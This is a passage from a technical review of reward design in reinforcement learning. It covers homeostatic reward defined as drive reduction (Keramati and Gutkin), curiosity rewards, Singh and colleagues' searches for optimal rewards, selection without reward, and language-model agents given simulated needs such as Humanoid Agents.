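If a single reward replaces every drive, the source of that reward matters a great deal. Researchers usually program it by hand. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) warns that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if someone has to program a reward for each new environment before an agent can enter it.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose that agents learn from "grounded rewards", which are signals from the environment that reflect the consequences of the agents' actions. They object to training an agent on experts' opinions of its actions, because the experts judge before anyone has seen the results and the agent therefore cannot discover strategies that they underrate. With grounded rewards, an agent that suggests cake recipes would learn from people who have eaten the cake, and one trying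 to slow global warming might learn from measurements of carbon dioxide. Their list of possible signals includes profit, exam results, energy consumption, hunger, pleasure and pain.

Silver and Sutton repeat the argument that even one such signal might be enough for broad intelligence. But they admit that an agent with a single fixed reward does not seem like an assistant that people can steer towards whatever they want. As one remedy, they suggest a neural network that calculates the reward, a single number, from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The agent learns to increase this reward, while the user's reports of satisfaction gradually change how the network calculates it.

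Suppose the network gives too much weight to steps, and the agent keeps suggesting walks at midnight. When the user complains of being tired, the network gives more weight to sleep, and the agent starts suggesting afternoon walks. Silver and Sutton expect that people could often correct a bad reward this way before it did serious damage, though they offer no guarantee.

The agent in this scheme still maximises one number, but a network selects and weighs several signals according to the current request. Drives and goals do much the same in Clarion, where a module also computes the reward from them. Silver and Sutton have moved some of what drives and goals do into the reward function, and someone still has to build or train that part.

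### Hunger, curiosity and goals in a reinforcement learner

A reinforcement learner can take account of its hunger if hunger is part of its state. Yoshida and colleagues describe the full state as combining an internal state, such as energy and water levels, with an external one, such as the agent's location. The agent then has separate value estimates for opening the fridge when hungry and when full.

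Those estimates differ only if hunger affects the reward the agent can get. The reward may depend on hunger directly, as it does when a designer defines reward as the reduction of a drive. Hunger may also limit what the agent can do, for example when a starving agent becomes too weak to climb the stairs. Either way, the number of states grows quickly. A house with 20 places and ten levels for each of three needs has 20 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 20,000 states, and an agent that keeps its estimates in a simple table has to visit each of them many times. A neural network reduces the number of visits needed by generalising between similar states.

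Curiosity can go into the reward itself, an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber was the first to suggest. A simple version, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues use in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, rewards the agent for doing what it has not done lately:

novelty reward = 1 − 1/c

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. Repeating the action immediately earns no reward, repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9, and repeating it after a hundred steps earns 0.99. The available reward grows until the agent takes the action again, then drops to zero, so it works like a small, separate hunger for each action in each state.

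Another kind of curiosity rewards surprise, which can leave an agent stuck in front of a television that shows random noise, because the noise never becomes predictable. A reward for learning progress avoids this:

learning-progress reward = earlier prediction error − recent prediction error

If the agent's error in predicting the noise was 0.9 last week and is still 0.9, it gets no reward from the television. If its error in predicting how a housemate plays cards has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5, it gets a reward of 0.3 from the card games. Once the agent predicts the housemate as well as it ever will, the reward disappears and the agent turns to something else. In Psi, by contrast, a correct prediction adds to the certainty tank even when the agent has learned nothing new.

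Yoshida and colleagues see curiosity as a complement to rewards based on bodily needs. For example, an agent that has found water but not food can drink there but must also explore.

Some reinforcement learners have explicit goals as well. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input beside the state:

action = policy(state, goal)

The agent receives a reward of 1 when the state matches the goal and 0 otherwise, so it can use one policy to reach either the fridge or the front door. If it sets out for the fridge and ends up at the sink, it can still learn by treating the trip as a successful attempt to reach the sink.

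Such an agent can also set its own goals. It might draw them from situations it has already seen and favour those where its success rate is changing. An agent that always manages to open the fridge, never manages to juggle eggs, and has improved from 40% to 55% at carrying a full bowl upstairs would practise carrying the bowl. In an earlier paper, also called *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) had the related aim of getting agents to build hierarchies of reusable skills that would help with later practical problems.

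A goal that an agent adopts in this way is as explicit as a goal in Clarion. A defender of the reward hypothesis can accept this and add that the agent has the goal only because practising with the bowl earns it reward.

### The search for the best reward

Before he and his co-authors wrote "Reward is enough", Satinder Singh had studied which reward a designer should choose. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish the reward, from which an agent learns, from its fitness, which stands in for reproductive success and plays no part in its learning. The best reward function r is the one that maximises

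average fitness, over many environments, of an agent that learns from r

Their agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, but these corners vary from one life to the next. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink its thirst returns with a probability of 10% per step.

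The agent is a Q-learner whose state consists of its position, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. Its reward depends only on hunger and thirst, which makes four combinations. Singh and his colleagues tried 3,240 ways of giving these combinations values between −1 and 1, and this one led to the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

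The top row matters most because the agent is hungry nearly all the time. It penalizes each step of thirst by 0.04, although fitness counts only eating. The best reward function based only on fitness distinguishes just hungry from not hungry. Every reward function that did better penalized thirst, and a penalty of about 0.04 worked best. Some other reward functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agent drank often and ate too little.

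In principle the agent could learn to drink without being penalised for thirst. Q-learning would pass value back from each meal to the drink that made it possible, and Singh and colleagues expect that, given enough time, rewarding only eating would lead to the fittest behaviour. But the agent has only one lifetime in which to learn, and with a penalty for thirst it learns sooner that going to the water is worthwhile.

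A second world contains two boxes, and in one version food appears in them only during the second half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 while a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore learned to find and open boxes during the 10,000 steps before any food appeared, which an observer might call play. When the food arrived, the agent already knew how to get it.

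A well-chosen reward had its largest effect in an experiment with the novelty formula. A simulated bird looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and can see it only when they are on the same square. Whenever the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of a different corridor.

| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
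| 0.147 × eating + 0.989 × novelty | 408.7 |

With a reward only for eating, the bird does far worse than if it wandered at random. It plans as if its present observation contained everything relevant, so it keeps expecting a worm where it found one before and gets stuck. The novelty reward makes it check the corridors one after another.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that such rewards help because they make up for an agent's limits. To test this, they let the bird see the worm from anywhere and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The novelty reward helped a bird that could plan only part of the way. When the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from any square, rewarding only eating worked just as well. When they hid the worm again, an agent that could keep track of the corridors it had checked ate about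 115 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with about 75 for the simpler agent with the best reward.

The claim that one reward is enough applies to a sufficiently capable learner. Animals and robots have limited time, memory and foresight, so adding a penalty for thirst and a reward for exploring can determine whether they eat at all. These terms are much like the drives a drive theorist would propose, but they still add up to one number, so the agent doesn't need a separate module for each.

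Singh and his colleagues made the search easier, though, by choosing the possible ingredients themselves, such as thirst, novelty and whether each box was open. With so few ingredients, they could try thousands of combinations. A search that also had to discover the ingredients would be much harder.

### Selection without a reward

In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) gives controllers no reward. Shkolnikov's long-term aim is to give AI agents an "artificial id", an internal drive that determines whether they continue, stop or change course, while a language model works out the details. The experiment tests a small part of this idea, which is whether a drive can arise in something too simple to reason.

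A simulated body moves in a dish with two sources, one of which holds the food. A controller pushes the body, and a weak automatic force pulls it towards a rough estimate of the food's position. In the worlds where sensing matters, the controller consists of only twenty adjustable numbers that turn sensor readings into pushes.

Every controller has a clock, which runs twenty times more slowly near food. When the clock runs out, the program randomly picks one of the controllers still alive and puts a slightly altered copy of it in control of the body, which keeps its position and speed. No controller can read its own clock, and none receives a score. Shkolnikov ran 2,048 of these lineages in parallel for 100 controller lifetimes, and repeated each condition with three random seeds.

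In the first world, the controllers came to push backwards almost constantly, which Shkolnikov had not planned. This kept the body too slow for its heading to change and, together with the automatic pull, held it just inside the feeding zone. A constant push that used no sensors worked equally well, so the controllers had not learned to steer, although a steering controller Shkolnikov built by hand did better.

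Shkolnikov then designed a second world in which the estimate of the food's position goes out of date. The best constant push now keeps the body near food only 40.5% of the time. The share of time near food started at 3.4%, and over the last twenty lifetimes it was 68.4%, 74.0% and 85.6% in the three runs, compared with 67.4% for a hand-built controller. The controllers were now using their sensors, since their performance fell sharply when Shkolnikov removed the signal for the food's direction.

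In a third world, Shkolnikov swapped left and right in that signal after 50 lifetimes. Populations that could no longer mutate steered away from the food and spent less than 1% of their time near it. Populations that kept mutating recovered in all three runs and again did better than any constant push.

An individual controller learns nothing during its life. The population improves because some controllers leave more copies than others, and the clock largely determines which. A controller that spends a share p of its time near food lasts

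1 / (1 − 0.95p)

times as long as one that never gets there. With p at 0.684 it lasts 2.9 times as long, and with p at 0.856 it lasts 5.4 times as long. The longer a controller lasts, the more often it is among the living when the program picks one to copy. Controllers that stay near food therefore spread, much as they would if the program scored each one on its time near food and copied the best.

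Shkolnikov accepts that selection supplies a fitness criterion in this way, and claims only that no controller receives or represents an objective for its task. In Singh and his colleagues' terms, the experiment has a fitness measure but no reward. Shkolnikov still had to choose where the clock would run slowly, and that choice shapes these lineages much as a reward function shapes a Q-learner.

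## Reward defined as the reduction of a drive

Singh and his colleagues tried thousands of reward functions to find out how much to penalize their agent for being thirsty. Homeostatic reinforcement learning derives this penalty from the agent's needs. The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the agent's drive, so a glass of water brings a large reward when the agent is thirsty and may bring a negative one when it is not.

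In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), the computational neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin turned Hull's drive-reduction hypothesis into a formula for reward. Their *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014) added simulations of animal experiments. They credit George Konidaris and Andrew Barto with an earlier agent that learned from differences in drive. Keramati and Gutkin's main contribution is a proof that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its needs as close as it can to their set points.

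### From deficits to a reward

Clarion gives each need its own drive, whereas Keramati and Gutkin combine all the deficits into one:

drive = (deficit₁ⁿ + deficit₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = drive before the event − drive after it

The drive is the m-th root of the sum of the n-th powers of the deficits, and a level above the set point counts the same as a level below it. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers. If only one need is unmet, the drive is its deficit squared. In the table, each bite supplies one unit of food.

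| Event | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food deficit falls from 3 to 2 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Food deficit falls from 2 to 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Food deficit falls from 1 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One more bite, past the set point | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Food deficit falls from 3 to 2, with a water deficit of 3 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 2.9 |

The agent gets a larger reward for a bite of food when it is hungrier, and it is punished for eating too much. Thirst cuts the reward for the first bite from 5 to 2.9, although the food relieves hunger just as much. This fits experiments in which thirst weakens an animal's responses for food. After the first bite, the agent would get only 0.8 for another bite but 4.2 for a sip of water. An agent that always took the largest immediate reward might keep switching between food and water, but a Q-learner also accounts for the delay of walking from one to the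 other.

The formula also makes the agent avoid risk. Suppose an agent with a food deficit of 3 can have one unit of food for certain, or toss a coin for two units or none. The certain unit earns 5. The toss earns 8 or 0, an average of 4, even though it supplies the same amount of food on average. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent learned to prefer a compartment with a steady energy supply to one whose supply had the same average but varied more.

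These effects depend on the exponents, for which the 2014 paper requires n > m > 1. A bite is worth more to a hungrier agent because n is larger than m, and one need reduces the reward for satisfying another because m is above 1. If m and n are both 2, the drive is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the set point, and an agent that lacks only food gets a reward of 1 for every bite, however hungry it is. The 2014 paper mistakenly gives m = n = 1 as the Euclidean case, but those values make the drive the sum of the deficits. Yoshida and colleagues swap the two letters, so they write the same condition as m > n > 1.

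The reward can also fall as a portion grows. To an agent with a food deficit of 1, portions of one, two and three units are worth 1, 0 and −3. Models that multiply the deficit by the amount of food give rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Keramati and Gutkin propose this difference as a test. The animal would have to eat the whole portion, though, because an animal that could leave some of the food would have no reason to avoid a large portion.

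Q-learning can use this reward without changing its update rule, as long as the agent's state includes its deficits. Habits are harder to handle because they store a value for each action without recording which need the action serves. In the 2011 paper, Keramati and Gutkin suggest that when the deficits change, the brain multiplies all these values by the new drive divided by the old one. The drive would then act like Hull's general energiser, since greater hunger would also strengthen the habit of going to the water. The correction is crude even for food. If the food deficit rises from 2 to 3, the rule multiplies the value of a bite by 2.25, but the true reward rises only from 3 to 5, a factor of about 1.67.

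### Why maximising this reward keeps the body stable

Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the drives after each step. The agent's total discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ appears once as −D₁ and once as +γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. Every later drive appears twice in the same way, so

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1, so the agent can increase the total reward only by reducing the discounted sum of later drives. In the next table, an agent with a food deficit of 3 eats at once, waits one step, or gets hungrier before it eats.

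| Food deficit over time | Total reward, γ = 0.9 | Discounted sum of later drives | Total reward, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 8.51 | 4.90 | 9 |
| 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 7.66 | 13.41 | 9 |
| 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6.19 | 28.07 | 9 |

The total reward in the top row is 9 − 0.1 × 4.90 = 8.51, and the other rows follow the same rule. Without discounting, the total depends only on the first and last drives, because each punishment for getting hungrier cancels against a later reward for eating.

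Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay healthy, and offer this as an explanation of why they do. In the reviews that eLife published of their paper, one reviewer called this argument bizarre. An animal whose temperature reaches 45°C dies, so it can't collect a reward for returning to a normal temperature. The reviewer thought that animals discount because the future is uncertain, which seems more plausible. The problem with γ = 1 also comes from defining reward as a difference. If the agent instead received a punishment equal to its drive after each step, the punishments on the three paths would total 5, 14 and 30 without any discounting.

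The proof compares only paths that start from the same state and end at the set point. This is a strong assumption, because a living body never stays there for long. Laurençon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, remove it by letting time run on without end and assuming that the body's levels stay within fixed bounds. They get

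total reward = present drive + ln(γ) × discounted future drive

where ln(γ) is negative, about −0.105 when γ is 0.9. The conclusion is the same, and the agent no longer has to finish at its set point.

If rewards stop when an agent dies, the total reward is the same as if its drive had stayed at its last level forever. Starving to death is then penalised as much as permanent starvation, which is reasonable. But an agent that dies in a fall when all its needs are met receives no penalty, because its last drive was zero. The designer has to penalise death separately or include a need, such as freedom from injury, that the fall would leave badly unmet.

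Another reviewer objected that Keramati and Gutkin had built the link between reward and stability into their definitions. The objection is largely right, since the proof takes only a few lines of algebra. The definitions are still useful because they make a vague idea quantitative, and some of their consequences are not obvious. For example, an agent may accept a larger deviation now to avoid a worse one later. Yoshida and colleagues compare this to a fever, which moves body temperature away from its set point but helps end an infection.

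### Simulated animals

Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals act before they have any deficit. Suppose a bell warns an animal that it is about to lose 2 degrees of body heat. If it does nothing, its temperature is normal at first and then 2 degrees too low. If it shivers and warms up by 1 degree beforehand, it is first 1 degree too warm and then 1 degree too cold. With a drive equal to the deviation squared, the two drives add up to 4 in the first case and only 2 in the second. Keramati and Gutkin showed in 2011 that the best response is to warm up by about half the coming drop, provided the discount factor γ is close to 1. This result also depends on the exponents. If the drive were the size of the deviation rather than its square, both sums would be 2, and with discounting it would be slightly better to do nothing.

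The 2014 paper applies this reasoning to an experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, who gave rats a daily injection of ethanol after a distinctive cue. Ethanol lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day but gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance.

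Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents could respond to the cue by starting a warming response or by doing nothing. Ethanol cooled them an hour later whichever they chose. The reward for each choice was the discounted reduction in drive over the following 24 hours. The agents gradually learned to warm up, and when the ethanol stopped coming, their temperature overshot as the rats' had. The simulation matched the rat results well, but the agents were given the warming response as one of only two options. It therefore shows that this reward can teach an agent to use a warming response it already has, but not how a rat acquires that response.

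David McFarland's experiment on drinking poses a different problem for drive reduction. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. Then the green key stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water into the mouths of one group and directly into the stomachs of the other. Animals that drank by mouth pecked the yellow key more and more, then less as they became full. Those that received water in the stomach never came to peck the key regularly, although the water reduced their thirst.

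To explain this, Keramati and Gutkin separate what the agent senses from what its body receives:

reward = drive now − drive expected from the taste

The body's water level changes by the amount actually delivered, but the agent learns from the amount its mouth detects. Water delivered straight to the stomach has no taste, so the agent expects it to have no effect, and pecking the key earns no reward. In the simulation of drinking by mouth, pecking rises while the agent learns what the key does and falls as its thirst disappears. Ordinary reinforcement learning explains the rise, and a simple homeostatic controller explains the fall. If half of each delivery goes by mouth and half into the stomach, the simulated agent ends up with the same total amount of water but pecks more slowly, which experimenters could test.

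The estimate from taste cannot fully explain what animals learn to prefer. In the 1988 experiment on eating, rats came to prefer a flavour because of the carbohydrate that went into their stomachs with it. Yoshida and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which mice learned to prefer fluids according to how well they rehydrated them. Some signal from the body must therefore correct the estimate later. Keramati and Gutkin allow for such learning but leave it out of their simulation of the stomach group. If they had included it, the agent might eventually have learned to peck the yellow key.

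In another simulation, they examine how an agent can learn to avoid a fatal state without visiting it. The agent starts 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge and moves one unit up or down at each step. At first, its chance of choosing the same direction ten times in a row is about one in a thousand. Whenever it returns to a state, it is less likely to move outwards again, because it has learned that doing so from there is punished. In a million trials, the agent never got more than 40 units from the set point.

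However, the largest deviation among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each was 61, so a fatal limit of 60 would have killed at least one of them. The method makes death unlikely when the fatal limit is many small steps away, but it would not protect an agent from a cliff or a poisonous berry, which can kill in one step. The agents also stayed within bounds when Keramati and Gutkin set γ to 1, so this kind of safety does not depend on discounting.

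The theory also predicts a burst of activity when a reward shrinks. Suppose a lever delivers 1 gram of food per press for the first hour and only 0.125 grams after that. The agent waits for its usual interval, presses once, and is still hungry. It has to press about eight times to get the usual amount, and then settles into pressing steadily at a faster rate. A controller that acts only when its level falls below a threshold would move to the faster rate without a burst.

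### Foods that mislead the agent

Rats work for saccharin even though it does not reduce their need for energy. On Keramati and Gutkin's account, its sweetness leads the animal to overestimate how much it will reduce that need. The proof that reward keeps the body stable does not apply in this case, because it assumes that the expected effects are right on average. If experience corrects the estimate, saccharin should gradually lose its reward value, which fits the finding by Beeler and colleagues that taste without nutrition is a weak reinforcer.

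Before they reviewed the paper, eLife's editors had raised a broader objection, that people overeat and take drugs, which hardly looks like homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin answer the point about food by adding a bonus T to the reward for very tasty foods, and the bonus does not depend on any need:

reward = drive before − drive after + T

If the drive is the deviation squared and each bite supplies K units, a bonus of T per bite has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). With T = 4 and K = 1, the set point effectively rises by 2. The first three bites past the true set point give rewards of −1 + 4 = 3, −3 + 4 = 1 and −5 + 4 = −1, so the agent stops two bites past it. The same bonus shifts the set point less when the food is more nourishing. In simulations where agents started 50 units short of energy, those with ordinary food stopped at the set point, while those with tasty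 food stayed above it.

The model describes overeating well enough, but Keramati and Gutkin needed the bonus, a reward that reduces no drive, to account for the behaviour. This supports the editors' point. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) takes a different approach to drugs. According to Yoshida and colleagues, its model relies on a set point that can change, and it reproduces both a gradual rise in drug-taking and relapses that depend on the dose. A changing set point preserves the definition of reward but makes the theory harder to refute.

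### Bigger worlds and neural networks

The 2014 simulations used a handful of states and actions. Laurençon and colleagues point out that in the earlier theory the body's internal levels don't change when the agent does nothing, so an agent could reach its set point once and never move again. Their agent's body runs down continuously. It walks, runs or turns in a closed area with four kinds of resource, and can see only part of the area at a time. Muscle fatigue stops it from running and eventually from walking, and if it goes too long without sleep, sleeping becomes its only option.

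The agent uses one neural network to predict how its body and surroundings will change and another to estimate its discounted future drive. After training, the second network gave lower estimates near whichever resource the agent lacked. The agent had therefore learned where to go for each need, although these estimates do not show how long it could survive.

*Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis* (Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi, 2023) describes earlier work as limited to small problems and uses deep networks to handle rich sensory input and continuous movement. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) had already used deep networks to train a simulated body to control its own movements. It compared several rewards from earlier studies, and the difference in drive between steps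 worked best. In theory, punishing the agent for its drive at every step would favour the same behaviour, so the difference probably works better because it is easier to learn from. The agent can tell immediately whether its last action helped.

A reward based on drives can also teach an agent how to explore. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025), an agent could look for food in one of three places or rest. Only one place had food at any time, and a visit there succeeded 90% of the time. The food had a 1% chance of moving at each step. The agent lost 0.05 units of energy per step and gained 0.12 from a meal, so it had to eat on about five steps in every twelve. It died if its energy went more than 1 unit above or below the set point. Starting from the set point, it would starve in about 20 steps without food and die of overeating in about 15 if it ate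 at every step.

The agent's network had a memory and received the agent's energy level and last action as input. When the food moved, the agent changed where it looked, and it survived longer than a version that did not receive its last action, which lasted only when the food happened to stay in one place. A third agent, which also received its last reward, learned more efficiently than either and soon survived for the full 2,000 steps. An agent can tell from its energy level alone that it has eaten, but it has to know what it just did to tell where the food was. Yoshida did not need a separate reward for curiosity, though exploration was easy with only three places to search.

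### Two agents with coupled needs

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, asked when an agent that regulates its own needs will feed another. They took the idea from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. In the simplest simulation, one agent, the possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to its partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and the simulation ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

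The drive is 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, so a meal earns a hungry possessor 2.94 before scaling. Yoshida and Man compared four possessors. One knew and cared only about its own energy. Another could also observe its partner's energy. A third could not observe it, but had a drive that included the partner's:

possessor's drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

The fourth had both the information and the coupling. With the coupling, the possessor gets a reward of 1.47 for feeding a hungry partner, half of what it gets from eating when it is hungry itself.

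Only the possessors with coupled drives kept both agents alive for long. The one that could not see its partner's energy passed food often and rather indiscriminately, while the one that could see it passed food mainly when the partner's energy was low. The same pattern appeared when the possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions. It also appeared in an open field where both agents could move and feed each other, but an accident occasionally left one unable to move until the other brought food.

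Yoshida and Man show that an uncoupled possessor in the simplest world always does best by eating, whatever it knows about its partner, which makes the failure of information without coupling less surprising. The prospect of the simulation ending does not deter the possessor from eating either, because an agent rewarded for reducing its drive loses nothing if the simulation stops while it is full. If the same possessor had been rewarded for every step it survived, it might have fed its partner out of self-interest. The experiment is therefore better evidence that coupling is sufficient for help in these worlds than that it is always necessary.

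In a further experiment, the possessor could not read its partner's energy directly. A fixed network, the same for both agents, converted each agent's energy into an "expression" of five numbers that the agent displayed. The possessor trained a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied the decoder to its partner's expression. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in the row of five positions. Where there are two figures, one is for a possessor that received its partner's raw expression and the other is for a possessor that received the decoded energy.

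| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | 356 and 342 | 368 and 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

Training the decoder clearly helped the possessor that had both. Unexpectedly, coupling through an untrained decoder also helped a good deal. Even a random decoder produces a number that varies with the partner's energy, which may be enough to encourage feeding, but Yoshida and Man leave the question open. The method assumes that the agents express their needs in the same way, so a possessor would misread a partner with a different body.

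### When the agent cannot read its own needs

Keramati and Gutkin assume that an agent knows its internal levels exactly. *Homeostasis after injury* drops this assumption. Its agent receives noisy signals from its body and estimates the probability of each internal state from everything it has sensed and done. An injured animal, for example, has to use its pain to judge how far a wound has healed, and may rest too long or too little if it judges wrongly.

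Active inference is a rival approach that starts from this uncertainty and uses no reward. The agent has preferred observations, such as those of a well-fed body, and favours plans that it expects to produce them and keep it informed about its state. Expected free energy is the score that combines these two aims. Keramati and Gutkin connect the approaches by proposing that their drive is equivalent to surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the organism in a given state. According to *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), the approaches differ in their objective, since active-inference models minimise expected free energy and do not explicitly regulate the body's resources.

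*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) uses active inference to study which need an agent should attend to. The agent looks for food and water on a 6 × 6 grid and has to survive for 60 steps. It gets four readings from its body: hunger, thirst, suffocation (which builds up while it stands in water) and a dummy signal. One version of the agent reads each signal correctly 65% of the time. Another reads the signal for the need it believes most urgent correctly 90% of the time and the others about 57% of the time, so the total accuracy is the same.

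Across 11 layouts, the agent that attended to its most urgent need survived 41.4% of trials, compared with 19.9% for the agent that spread its attention evenly. Attending to the least urgent need was worse than either. The task was hard, and even a planner that knew exactly how the world worked survived only about 66% of trials. On easy layouts, where hunger was usually the main problem, always attending to hunger worked as well as switching to the most urgent need. Switching was better by 23.5 percentage points when the greater need alternated between food and water. These comparisons are between active-inference agents, so they support selective attention more than they support using active inference instead of a homeostatic reward.

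*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) makes the task harsher. Drinking puts the agent under water, where it loses two levels of oxygen per step, and it recovers only one per step on land. Running out of oxygen is now fatal. Keramati and Gutkin's formula can represent such a conflict. Suppose a drink reduces the water deficit by 2 and increases the oxygen deficit by 2. With a water deficit of 3 and no oxygen deficit, the drink earns a reward of 4.9. If the oxygen deficit is already 1, the drink earns nothing because the two deficits swap values, so the agent has a reason to recover oxygen before drinking.

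### Set points and needs beyond the body

One of eLife's reviewers called the distance from a set point in a "homeostatic space" a convenient fiction that matches no biological property, and another complained that the exponents were arbitrary. Keramati and Gutkin reply that evolution sets the exponents and the set points. That may be so, but it doesn't provide values to use in a simulation. Some biologists doubt that bodies have set points at all. They think a stable weight is just where opposing processes balance, much as the level of a lake depends on inflow and evaporation. Keramati and Gutkin answer that such a system can still be described by a drive that is lowest at the balance point. This is convenient, but a drive inferred from where the body settles cannot explain why it settles there.

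The choice of set point matters more for artificial agents, which have no evolutionary history to supply one. According to *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), changing the set point can cause sudden switches in the best behaviour even when the environment stays the same. A designer who slightly adjusts an agent's desired energy level may therefore get a different routine rather than a slightly stronger drive to seek energy. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) gives homeostasis a smaller role. Its agents search for a target and earn a reward for the task, while a low battery or a shortage of time only adds a penalty. The designer therefore sets the agents' goal, and their needs encourage them to pursue it with less energy and time.

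Keramati and Gutkin accept that their theory covers only rewards that have an underlying regulatory system, and call social and novelty rewards a key challenge. Yoshida and colleagues are more optimistic, citing evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates hunger and thirst, also track an animal's need for company. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* lists social variables alongside bodily ones among the quantities an agent must keep within bounds. Company suits this treatment fairly well, since people can have too little or too much of it.

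Money is a harder case. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal by Juechems and Summerfield that people set themselves financial goals, which act as set points. But in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, overshooting is as bad as falling short, so someone who wants to save £10,000 and ends up with £12,000 would have a drive to get rid of £2,000. The theory could use a drive that stays at zero once the person reaches the goal, but then extra money would be worth nothing. It could instead let the goal rise with the savings, but then the person might never be satisfied.

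## Language-model agents given needs and values

A language model can read a description of an agent's needs and propose something to do about them, while ordinary code keeps track of the needs and carries out the actions. The designer then does not have to specify how relevant each goal is to each drive, as a Clarion modeller does, because the model has already learned from its training text that rice relieves hunger and that laughter in the next room means company. The episode in which Sun's version of Clarion with language models fetches a knife was only imagined, but other researchers have built agents of this kind and compared them with competing agents.

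### Humanoid Agents: needs that interrupt a plan

*Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) adds needs to Generative Agents, an earlier program in which language-model characters plan a whole day in the morning, divide the plan into 15-minute activities and carry them out. The characters change their plans only when they observe something in their surroundings, so one that planned to go to bed at midnight would not nap at three in the afternoon, even if it was supposed to be tired.

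Each character in Humanoid Agents has five needs: fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy. Each need is scored from 0 to 10 and starts at 5, except energy, which starts at 10. After each activity, the program uses ChatGPT 3.5 to identify which needs the activity satisfied and raises those by 1. Each of the others has a fixed chance of falling by 1. Over five hours, fullness and health fall by about 1 point, fun and social contact by 4, and energy by 5.

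A need has no effect on the plan until its level drops to 3. The program then converts the level into a phrase. For fullness, the phrases are "slightly hungry" at 3, "hungry" at 2, "very hungry" at 1 and "extremely hungry" at 0. The model receives the phrase with the rest of the day's plan and outputs whether the plan should change and, if so, a revised plan. A very hungry character might snack while working if dinner is three hours away. The threshold resembles Simon's, except that crossing it only prompts the model to evaluate whether to interrupt the plan.

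Wang, Chiu and Chiu tested the effect of each need by starting eight characters' days with that need at zero and comparing the time they spent satisfying it with a normal day. Time spent on health rose by 156% on average, on rest by 56%, on eating by 35% and on socializing by only 12%. Characters who started the day bored spent 9% less time than usual on fun.

The three needs with large effects are among those that Abraham Maslow's hierarchy treats as most basic. The researchers also mention that fun may have had a smaller effect because the characters normally spend about 11 of their 18 waking hours on things they enjoy, which leaves little room for more. The way the program scores activities may matter as much. Three people labelled 10.4% of the activities in one simulated day as fun, while the model labelled 44.4% as fun, including routine work such as helping regular customers. Twenty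 activities fit into five hours. By the model's count, about nine of them raise the level of fun, which falls at most four times in that period, so a character who starts at zero soon stops being bored. By the human count, there would be about two rises and three or four falls, and the boredom would last. The model also tended to count handling other people's medicine as an improvement in a pharmacist's own health.

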